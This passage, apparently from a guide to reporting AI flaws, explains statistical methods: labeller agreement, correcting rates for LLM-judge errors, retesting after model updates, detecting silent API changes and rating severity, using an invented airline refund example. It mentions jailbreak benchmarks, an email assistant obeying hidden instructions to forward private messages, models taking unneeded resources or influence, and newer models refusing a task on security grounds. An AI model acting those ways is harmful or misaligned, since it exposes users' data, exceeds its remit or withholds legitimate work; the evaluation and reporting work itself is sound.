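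It helps to record more detail than a yes or no. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which labellers rate separately whether an answer treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives real help with it. A separate document specifies which ratings amount to a violation, so the organisers can move the threshold without changing the labelling instructions. The customer could similarly label answers "firm promise", "hedged promise" or "no promise" and state that the first two count. If the airline disagrees that a hedged promise such as "you should be eligible" counts, it can quickly recount using the existing labels.

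The software used at the 2024 DEF CON event gave participants no way to label outputs, so they had to explain their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues call human labelling the "single most powerful potential addition" to the tools, and found that their automated scorers "proved more confusing than useful". Spot checks also found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. Such mismatches are much easier to find when every output has a label.

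The report should also identify who labelled the outputs, what instructions they had, how they chose which outputs to review and whether they knew which system had produced them. If a model did the scoring, Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping its version, instructions, settings and threshold, and any verdicts the software couldn't interpret.

### Measuring agreement between two people

Suppose the customer and a friend separately label 100 transcripts from earlier practice chats. They both mark 17 as promises and 77 as fine, and disagree about the other six, so they agree on 94%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the transcripts are fine. The customer marked 79 as fine, so a friend who marked every transcript as fine without reading any would have agreed with her 79% of the time.

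Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if each person assigned the same number of each label at random. The customer marked 21 transcripts as promises and her friend marked 19, so *pₑ* is 0.21 × 0.19 + 0.79 × 0.81, or 0.68, and kappa is 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the friend who didn't read the transcripts would get.

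The two then discuss the six disputed transcripts and settle on 20 promises and 80 other answers. They should report their agreement from before the discussion, since that shows how clear the rule was on its own.

In the MLCommons benchmark, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two ratings it was based on, so reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 answers, so agreement on most of the set is unknown.

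Agreement also can't show that the labels are right. Two people who misread the refund policy in the same way will agree perfectly. Automated judges can share mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges used in jailbreak research, found several kinds of request on which the judges were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

### Correcting the rate for a judge's mistakes

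The customer should probably read all 200 chats, since they are short enough to finish in an afternoon. An airline with 50,000 logged conversations is more likely to need an automated judge. But suppose a language model scored the customer's 200 chats and flagged the 30 promises.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other outputs that it leaves unflagged. To measure the judge's accuracy, the customer runs it on the 100 transcripts that she and her friend labelled. It flags 18 of the 20 promises, a sensitivity of 90%, and leaves 76 of the 80 other answers unflagged, a specificity of 95%.

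If the true rate is θ, the flagged outputs consist of the real cases that the judge catches and its false alarms among the rest. The observed rate *p* is therefore, on average,

$$p=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in θ gives

$$p=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,\theta+(1-\text{specificity})$$

and solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

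$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. For the customer, the corrected rate is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.85, or about 11.8%. This means about 24 of the 200 answers were probably real promises. The judge caught about 21 of them and wrongly flagged about nine of the other 176.

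Errors can be this one-sided in practice. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, had people label 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed only three of the 186 answers they labeled unsafe but flagged 43 of the 314 they labeled safe. Its verdicts matched the human labels 90.8% of the time, but it classified 45.2% of the answers as unsafe, compared with 37.2% for the human labelers.

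A simpler remedy is to reread everything the judge flagged. For the customer, that means rereading 30 chats instead of 200. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the two or three promises the judge probably missed, so the result will be slightly low.

Some apparent false alarms point to real mistakes of another kind. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 answers that a judge seemed to have flagged wrongly and found no clear false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different factual error from the one the reference label covered. The same could happen to the customer if she asked the model to flag any mistake about refunds but she and her friend labelled only promises.

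### Why false alarms can outnumber real cases

Suppose the customer's judge scores 1,000 chats with a better assistant that makes a false promise only 1% of the time. The judge flags nine of the ten false promises and about 50 (5%) of the 990 other answers. The observed rate is about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flags are wrong. With this judge, wrong flags outnumber correct ones whenever the true rate is below about 5.3%.

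A judge can have high overall accuracy even when many of the answers it flags are false positives. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same human-labelled answers. In one dataset, 73 of 330 answers were successful jailbreaks. One judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successful jailbreaks.

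False alarms distort results even more when a test counts a prompt as a success if the judge flags any of its outputs. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently each time, would count about 39.5% of prompts as successes after 50 attempts each, and 63% after 100, even if the system never failed. False alarms could therefore have contributed to the 50% in their repeated-request experiment, though the manual estimate of 42% suggests they weren't the main cause.

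The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. If the customer's judge had flagged only 3% of the answers, the corrected rate would be −2.4%, because a judge with 95% specificity should flag about 5% even when no answers have the flaw. A slightly negative result can be due to chance, but a large negative result means that the error rates used in the correction don't apply to these outputs.

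The MLCommons benchmark has this problem. On the human-labelled answers, its judge missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. In the benchmark, the judge flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks, so the formula gives a corrected violation rate of −42%. The labelled answers may have been harder to judge than the benchmark's. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another.

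### Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates

Eighteen out of 20 is a small sample, so the judge's true sensitivity could easily be 80% or 97%. An interval for the corrected rate has to include this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty from the test itself. Lee and colleagues combine them in the variance:

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}{(s_0+s_1-1)^2}$$

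Here *s₁* is the sensitivity, measured on *m₁* real cases, and *s₀* is the specificity, measured on *m₀* other outputs. The table applies their method, including its small-sample adjustments, to the customer's corrected rate, again treating her 200 outputs as 67 independent trials.

| Evidence about the judge | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 4% to 24% |
| 100 labelled transcripts (18 of 20 and 76 of 80 correct) | 1% to 26% |
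| 50 labelled transcripts (9 of 10 and 38 of 40 correct) | 0% to 28% |

With only 50 labelled transcripts, the customer can't rule out that every flag was a false alarm.

More chats can't remove this uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 30% of an unlimited number of outputs. Getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide still takes about 200 human-labelled examples.

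When the behaviour is rare, most of the labelling should go to outputs that don't show it, because there are many of them and each could be a false alarm. In the customer's case, uncertainty about the specificity adds about seven times as much to the variance as uncertainty about the sensitivity, even though she has four times as many examples for estimating the specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling.

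The denominator shows whether the correction is worth attempting. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator gets small. For the MLCommons judge the denominator is 0.46, so the correction more than doubles any error in the observed rate.

A reporter can also use simulation instead of the formula, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. The judge in that study correctly classified 61 of 70 matching pairs of comments and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. The researchers randomly drew new values for these two accuracy rates 10,000 times, resampled their data each time, and used the middle 95% of the corrected results as their interval.

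### Testing the judge on the right outputs

The share of real cases can differ between the labelled set and the main test, but the judge must make mistakes at the same rates in both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only when the labelled data are representative of the outputs to be scored.

A judge's error rate can vary by subject, even within one project. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge missed 23.6% of the real successes overall, but 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Labellers who weren't shown the earlier verdicts relabelled the cases where the judge and the humans disagreed. This is a sensible check, but it can't find cases where both made the same mistake.

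A judge's published accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how it will do on new outputs. Mu's best judge agreed with human labels on 92.3% of answers in one dataset and 95.2% in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 human labels, found that four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One of its judges, the HarmBench classifier, had an accuracy of 88.3% on Mu's first dataset but as low as 45% on one model's answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

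Part of the explanation may be that the audit's labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. But Mu's second dataset also left out refusals, and the judges still did well on it. Differences in the models, attacks and definition of harm probably also contribute. A reporter who uses a model judge should therefore label a sample of their own outputs, whatever accuracy its developers claim.

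Comparing two systems requires a labeled sample from each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed failures in the first system and mostly false alarms in the second. If the airline customer compares the website's assistant with the one in the app, she and her friend should label transcripts from both.

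## Repeating the test on other versions and deployments

Suppose the airline updates its website's assistant a few weeks after the customer's report. She asks her question again in the same 40 wordings, five times each in new chats, and the judge flags 10 of the 200 answers, down from 30. The assistant may have improved, but chance or the judge's mistakes could also explain some of the drop. Her results also don't show how the airline's app or other companies' assistants would answer.

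What a retest can show depends on how the system differs from the one in the original test.

| System in the retest | If the behaviour appears | If it doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration | The behaviour can occur, and there is more evidence about its rate | The reported rate may be too high, if there were enough trials |
| Later version of the same product | The flaw survived the update or came back | The flaw may be gone or rarer, but the original report still stands |
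| Another product built on the same model | The model probably contributes to the flaw, so other products may share it | The products' instructions, filters, tools or model versions may make the difference |
| Another developer's model | Both models have the weakness, perhaps because of similar training data | There is little new evidence about the original system |

Only a retest on the same configuration checks the original claim directly, and small differences in settings can change the result. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and operators can switch this off to save time and money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on partly harmful medical advice, then tested whether they would turn down resources or influence that their task didn't require.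 With reasoning on, a copy trained on 75% harmful advice turned them down only 1.2 percentage points less often than one trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. An engineer who retests with reasoning on could miss a flaw that customers see with it off.

Switching between a chat window and an API can also change the results. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that models averaged 3.4 points higher on accuracy and 2.1 points higher on consistency through the API than through chat interfaces. For ChatGPT, the performance gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

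The difference between API and website behaviour doesn't always go the same way. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with two versions of ChatGPT about subjects such as conspiracy theories and mania. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. The study had only 14 conversations per model and access route, and the researchers assumed, based on OpenAI's documentation, that both routes used the same model. But the results are a good reason not to present an API test as evidence of how often website users see a flaw.

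### Changes behind an unchanged name

A product can change in several ways while its name stays the same:

- Update: the developer replaces or retrains the model, or the operator edits the system prompt.
- Routing: the service sends different requests to different models or servers.
- Filters: the operator adds or adjusts a check on inputs or outputs.
- Staged release: some users get a new version before others.

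Some of these changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. From outside, a fault like this can look like ordinary random variation, because most requests still get a normal answer.

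Providers may also have commercial reasons to vary the model they serve. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists using compressed models to save money, lighter models at busy times and different versions for different kinds of query. These are possibilities, and the researchers don't claim to have caught providers doing each of them.

A staged release can produce a rate that matches neither version. If half of the customer's chats reach the old assistant and half reach the new one, the judge will flag about 10% of the answers, although the two versions' rates are 15% and 5%. If the airline instead assigns each browser a version, the customer may see only one version. The mixture is easier to notice if she records the time of every chat and spreads the test over several days and browsers.

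Kirgis and colleagues saw an apparent reversal in the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour when they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a weaker case, in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent infrastructure change, but when a model's outputs vary, a single pass followed by a single failure could easily be chance.

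Customers of resellers may not get the model they asked for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. To check their detection methods, the researchers imitated the substitutions they had observed, including a service that claimed to offer GPT-5 but ran GLM-4-9B, another developer's model. A reporter who uses a reseller should therefore name it in the report.

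### How researchers detect silent changes

An early study from 2023 compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. According to Kaplan, the researchers also measured how often a single version's answers differed when they repeated a question, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. Those versions were openly distinct, but later studies looked for changes that providers hadn't announced.

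*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the probabilities behind an answer. The researchers repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compare an earlier set of replies with a later one:

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

Here *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later replies, and *T* is the number of different tokens. To check whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the test shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculates *S* each time. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the real ones, the system has probably changed.

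For long-term monitoring, the researchers used a stricter rule that compared each endpoint (one provider's access point for one model) with its own recent variation. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to share details and two others didn't reply, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed.

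Many services don't reveal token probabilities; only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to different providers, did. Chauvin and colleagues therefore developed a method for detecting model changes that needs only the output text. They look for short prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, so that repeating the prompt at the lowest temperature sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one token appears.

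The researchers used up to five such prompts per endpoint and sampled each one three times a day. If two tied tokens each appear half the time, all three samples will match by chance in a quarter of cases. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about 1 in 1,000. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B.

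Other researchers compare a service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to run. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), one such audit of services offering Llama models found that a third differed from the trusted copy.

These methods can't show whether a particular flaw is still there. Log probability tracking can't tell a change of model from a change of hardware, and *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which tests whether a service matches its provider's claims, cautions that a difference doesn't mean the service performs worse. A new filter for refund questions might also leave the reply to "x" unchanged. An airline or database can best use these methods as a cheap signal to repeat the full test.

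### Comparing 30 flags with 10

For the airline customer, the question is whether a drop from 15% to 5% is larger than chance would normally produce. The standard test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *p̂* is the overall rate, 40 flags in 400 answers, or 10%. If all the answers are independent, the standard error is 3 percentage points and *z* is about 3.3. If the assistant hadn't changed, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so this looks like strong evidence of a drop.

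But applying the design effect of 3 from the customer's first test raises the standard error to 5.2 points and lowers *z* to about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold.

She can recover much of the lost precision by comparing each wording with itself. Some wordings are harder than others for both versions, and those differences cancel when she subtracts one result from the other. Miller recommends this whenever two models answer the same questions. The variance of the difference is

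$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_1)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_2)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p_1,\hat p_2)$$

The last term is the gain from pairing. It is large when both versions struggle with the same wordings, and zero when their results are unrelated. The customer's invented results are:

| Flags in five answers before the update | Flags in five answers after it | Number of wordings |
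|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 26 |

The 40 differences average 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so *z* is about 3.1. The 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 16 points.

A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. Twelve wordings improved, one got worse and 27 stayed the same. If the update had made no difference, each wording that changed would have been equally likely to improve or get worse, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur about 0.3% of the time.

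When each version answers each prompt only once, this calculation is called McNemar's exact test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare its Yiddish language model with Llama, counting only the items that exactly one of the two got right. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document dataset, warns that a test for unpaired results would be invalid and less powerful when every prompt runs on the same documents.

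It also helps to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan ran every version of his models twice on the same questions. On one set, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. The customer could also have run her test twice before the update.

A small test can easily miss a real improvement. Kaplan calculates that a change must be at least 2.8 standard errors for a test to detect it 80% of the time. For the customer, that is about 9 percentage points with pairing and 15 without. If the update had cut the rate from 15% to 10%, she would probably have found no significant difference.

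### Whether the remaining flags are real

The customer's judge flagged 10 of the updated assistant's 200 answers. With a specificity of 95%, it would flag about that many even if the assistant made no false promises. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a true rate of false promises of about 11.8% before the update and 0% after it.

The ten remaining flags may therefore all be false alarms. But nine of them come from three wordings that also produced flags before the update. The assistant may still make false promises when customers use those wordings, or the judge may be misreading the same kind of answer each time. The customer can find out by reading the ten answers. She should also reread the 30 flagged answers from the first test, because removing false alarms from only the second test would exaggerate the improvement.

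Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes largely cancel in a comparison if they stay the same for both versions. The customer's false alarms do cancel, since they add the same number of points to both rates for correct answers. The judge's errors still shrink the difference slightly, so with her judge, a 10-point drop in flags corresponds to a drop of about 11.8 points in actual false promises.

The judge may make different mistakes after the assistant is updated. The new version might replace "you'll get a full refund" with "many customers in your situation get their money back", which could be harder for the judge to classify. The customer therefore needs labelled answers from both versions.

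### Retesting after a claimed fix

If the airline says it has fixed the flaw, the customer should test three things:

1. The original prompts, with the same number of trials and the same scoring rule.
2. Fresh wordings that the airline hasn't seen.
3. Legitimate requests that the assistant should still approve.

Reusing the original prompts allows the paired comparison above. She should run all 40, not only the wordings that did worst before, because those are likely to do better next time even without a fix.

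New wordings show whether the fix works beyond the examples in the report. This is particularly important if the developer used those examples to make the fix. Cattell and colleagues say one advantage of structured reports is that vendors can easily add them to both training and test data. But if the same prompts go into both, the assistant could learn to handle those 40 wordings and still fail on new ones.

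Ideally, the customer would test some extra wordings before the fix and withhold their exact text until after the retest. She could then compare both versions on prompts that the airline couldn't have trained on. This leaves the airline with fewer examples to work with, so she should hold back only a small share.

Legitimate requests matter because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass the other two tests. She could ask for refunds on bookings made less than 24 hours ago, or on flights the airline cancelled. If the assistant approved 98% of these requests before the fix but only 75% afterward, the airline has fixed one flaw but introduced another.

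*Test Before You Deploy* reports a similar problem in a comparison of Claude models. On a task with missing data, three newer models returned an empty result because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 completed the task. The example shows why a retest should include tasks that the system used to complete, although Haiku's answer wasn't necessarily better.

### Keeping the evidence and testing again

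A later version of an AI system can bring back a flaw that an earlier one had fixed. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that a reporting system should preserve the data behind each accepted report and periodically check whether the flaw has returned.

The proposal doesn't specify how often to check or how many trials to run. If the refund flaw came back at its original 15% rate, the airline would need 19 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and more if it came back at a lower rate.

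Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the airline compares the assistant's new results with the original ones every month, and investigates any difference large enough that chance alone would produce it at most 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger test before anyone reopens the report.

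*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. It also proposes a simple measure of change, the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes:

$$D=\Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x)\ne g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. For the airline, the types could be "promise" and "no promise". As *RADE* notes, a change isn't necessarily a failure, and the measure misses changes in an answer's content if its type stays the same.

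When outputs vary, the measure must also be compared with a baseline. With a 15% rate and the correlation of 0.5 from the customer's first test, an unchanged assistant would give different outcomes in about 13% of pairs of answers to the same wording (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 × 0.5), so a *D* of 13% would not be evidence of a change.

Preserved data also protect the reporter when a later test finds nothing. If the airline updates the assistant on Monday and an engineer can't reproduce the false promise on Tuesday, the engineer has tested a different system. The customer's saved conversation still shows what the old version did. The airline should record how many trials it ran on the new version without seeing the flaw, rather than mark the report as invalid.

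An airline that has kept the old version can run a fairer check by restoring that version's system prompt, filters and tools and repeating the customer's questions. If 200 trials produced no false promises, that would cast doubt on the rate she reported, but not on her claim that a false promise occurred.

### One report for several affected systems

A report that covers several products should list each system separately, with its own configuration, expected behaviour and counts. An invented summary for the airline case might be:

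| System | Flagged answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's website, before the update | 30 of 200 (15%) | 8.4% to 25.5% |
| Airline's website, after the update | 10 of 200 (5%) | 1.8% to 13.1% |
| Airline's app | 24 of 200 (12%) | 6.2% to 21.9% |
| Another airline's website, using another developer's model | 8 of 200 (4%) | 1.3% to 11.7% |

The intervals treat each set of 200 answers as 67 independent trials and don't correct for the judge's mistakes. With this judge, the eight flags for the other airline could easily all be false alarms, so the customer should read those answers before telling that airline it has a flaw. She also needs to check the airline's refund policy, because the same promise could be correct under it.

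Adding the rows together gives 72 flags in 800 answers, or 9%, which isn't the rate for any of the four systems. The combined rate also depends on how much testing each system got. If the customer had tested the other airline 1,000 times and found the same 4% rate, the combined rate would be 6.5%, even though none of the systems had changed.

Rankings need similar caution. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims that one model did better than another held up only when the analysis paired the results by question and allowed for the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 54% chance of at least one apparently significant difference at the 5% level.

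The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A reporter who only wants to show that several systems have the flaw can avoid the problem by giving the evidence for each system without ranking them.

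## Rating severity and estimating who is affected

Before the airline decides how urgently to fix its assistant, it needs to know more than how often the false promises occur. Four quantities affect how serious a flaw is, and a flaw can be high on one and low on another:

- Harm of one occurrence: what a single false promise costs the customer or the airline.
- Success rate: how often it happens per trial.
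- Exposures: how often people use the system in a way that could produce the behaviour.
- Ease of deliberate triggering: how much skill and how many attempts someone needs to bring it about on purpose.

### What "high" can hide

Someone could reasonably rate each of these invented flaws "high":

| Flaw | Harm of one occurrence | Success rate | Exposures | Deliberate triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
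| Airline assistant promises refunds | Usually the price of a ticket | 11.8% | 20,000 questions a month | Easy, because anyone can open a new chat |
| Chatbot gives an adult dose for a toddler | Possible serious injury | 10%, from only ten trials | Unknown | Few people have a reason to try |
| Email assistant obeys hidden instructions and forwards private messages | Severe for the victim | 5% | Only people an attacker writes to | Takes a crafted email, which the assistant reads once |

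An engineer can't tell what to do from the label alone. The airline could start by correcting its assistant's instructions. The chatbot's developer might block questions about children's doses the same day, and the email assistant's developer might stop it from forwarding anything without the user's approval.

Multiplying the quantities also loses information. A 10% chance of losing €100 and a 0.01% chance of losing €100,000 both average €10 per conversation, but the larger loss might ruin a customer who could absorb the smaller one. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring system for AI risks, multiplies likelihood by impact but adds simulations to capture rare, extreme outcomes. A flaw report can avoid the problem by listing the four quantities separately.

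### From a rate to a number of wrong answers

Suppose the airline's assistant answers 20,000 refund questions a month. At the corrected rate of 11.8%, the version the customer first tested would have given about 2,350 wrong answers a month. Her interval for that rate was 1% to 26%, so the number could be from about 200 to 5,200.

Even that range is valid only if her test prompts resemble real use. She tested only requests from people who had booked more than 24 hours earlier and had no special reason for a refund. If 8,000 of the 20,000 questions are like these, the estimate falls to about 940, plus any mistakes the assistant makes on the other 12,000.

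The number of wrong answers can differ from the number of people affected. One customer may ask three times and get two false promises, while another may ignore a false promise because a phone agent corrects it. The estimate also applies only to the period before the airline updated the assistant.

The airline can get a better estimate from its own logs. If its staff read 500 randomly chosen refund conversations from the old version and find 30 false promises, the rate is 6%, with a Wilson interval of 4.2% to 8.4%, or roughly 850 to 1,700 wrong answers a month. This range is much narrower than the customer's, and the sample reflects the real mix of refund questions.

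A flaw that few testers would see can still be important if enough people are exposed to it. At a rate of 0.1%, a customer who ran 200 trials would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one false promise, but the airline would still give about 20 a month.

### When an attacker can keep trying

A rate of 0.1% offers even less protection against someone trying to trigger the behaviour. Suppose the assistant reveals another passenger's booking details in one attempt out of 1,000. By the at-least-once formula, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), rising to about 95% after 3,000 attempts. An attacker with a simple script may find this easy, though an honest passenger would probably never see the flaw.

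The calculation fails in several situations:

- The service intervenes. If it blocks an attacker after 50 attempts, the chance of success is only about 5%, unless the attacker can open new accounts.
- The attempts aren't independent, for example because the service reuses a stored answer.
- The rate is an average over very different prompts. An attacker who keeps repeating one that never works will get nothing.
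- The attacker learns. Someone who adjusts each prompt after seeing the last answer can do better than 63%.
- The attacker can't recognise success. The model might invent plausible booking details in many of the other 999 answers, and the attacker would have to work out which ones are real.

A report about a possible attack should include the number of attempts, how long they took, whether the service blocked any, and how the reporter knew which ones worked.

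### Harm to one person and harm to society

A single rating can also obscure the difference between harm to an individual and harm to society, so FLARE-AI has a separate rating for each. The academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted gave the examples of excessive flattery and subtle misinformation, which may do little damage to any one reader but a lot when millions of people see it.

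Either the individual or the societal rating can be higher. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong opening hours for polling stations might make each voter wait only a short time, but could affect an election if enough people rely on it. If an assistant reveals one patient's medical record, the harm to that patient may be severe while the effect on society is small. In the airline example, a false promise might do moderate harm to a customer and minor harm to society.

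The societal rating combines the success rate with the number of people exposed, so it can't replace either figure. The FLARE-AI paper's example report has only one severity field, so a recipient can't tell whether a rating of "high" refers to individuals, society or both.

FLARE-AI also has a field for the groups affected. Academic researchers found options such as "vulnerable populations" and "developers" too vague, partly because "developers" could mean people who train a model or people who build products with it. The designers kept a menu but added a text box where reporters can specify who they mean. The airline customer could write "people who ask the website's assistant about a refund more than 24 hours after booking", which is more useful than "consumers" because the airline can look for these people in its logs.

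### How severity scales treat unreliable behaviour

Existing scales disagree about whether an unreliable flaw is more or less severe than one that occurs every time.

CVSS 4.0, the scoring system used for software vulnerabilities, has no field for an attack's success rate. It rates factors such as whether the attacker needs an account, how complex the attack is, and how it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. The closest metric, Attack Requirements, records whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which may mean the attack takes several tries. It has only two values, so an attack that works half the time can get the same rating as one that works once in 1,000 tries.

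OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, uses CVSS 4.0 as the starting point for its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. The system is for AI agents. In version 0.8, OWASP adds points to the CVSS score because an agent's abilities can make an ordinary vulnerability more dangerous:

$$\text{score}=\left[B+(10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right]\times M$$

Here *B* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tool access and memory. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* depends on whether anyone has demonstrated or used the attack, and is normally 0.97. *M* is 1 unless the operator can show effective protections, which can lower *M* to 0.67.

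One of the ten factors is non-determinism, meaning how much the system's behaviour varies for the same input. A fixed, rule-based system scores 0, one with high variance and weak safeguards scores 1, and a higher score raises the severity. This makes some sense as a description of the system, since operators find unpredictable agents harder to guard against. But the factor doesn't measure how often a particular flaw occurs, even though OWASP argues that assessors of such systems should think in terms of probability.

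In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced a separate scale for flaws in the company's own products. Ratings depend mainly on what an attacker can achieve. For instance, Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if it lets the attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and "important" if the user has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence the text the model produces, Microsoft treats the problem as a "content-related issue" and assesses it outside this scale.

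Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but its table doesn't include success rates. It counts attacks that infer private information from a model's answers only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident or accurate, though it doesn't publish a threshold. The attacker who can't tell real booking details from invented ones might not meet that requirement.

A newer proposal covers jailbreaks that get around a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Anthropic's early draft has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", and four ratings:

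- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The last two divide the ease of deliberately triggering a flaw into how hard the technique is to discover and how hard it is to use. A technique that is hard to discover may be simple to use once someone posts it online, so the risk could change quickly.

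Under the draft, unreliable output normally lowers the severity, because an attacker who gets many useless answers needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Assessors can still raise the final level above the calculated one if a single output is dangerous enough, even if the technique rarely works, but they can't lower it.

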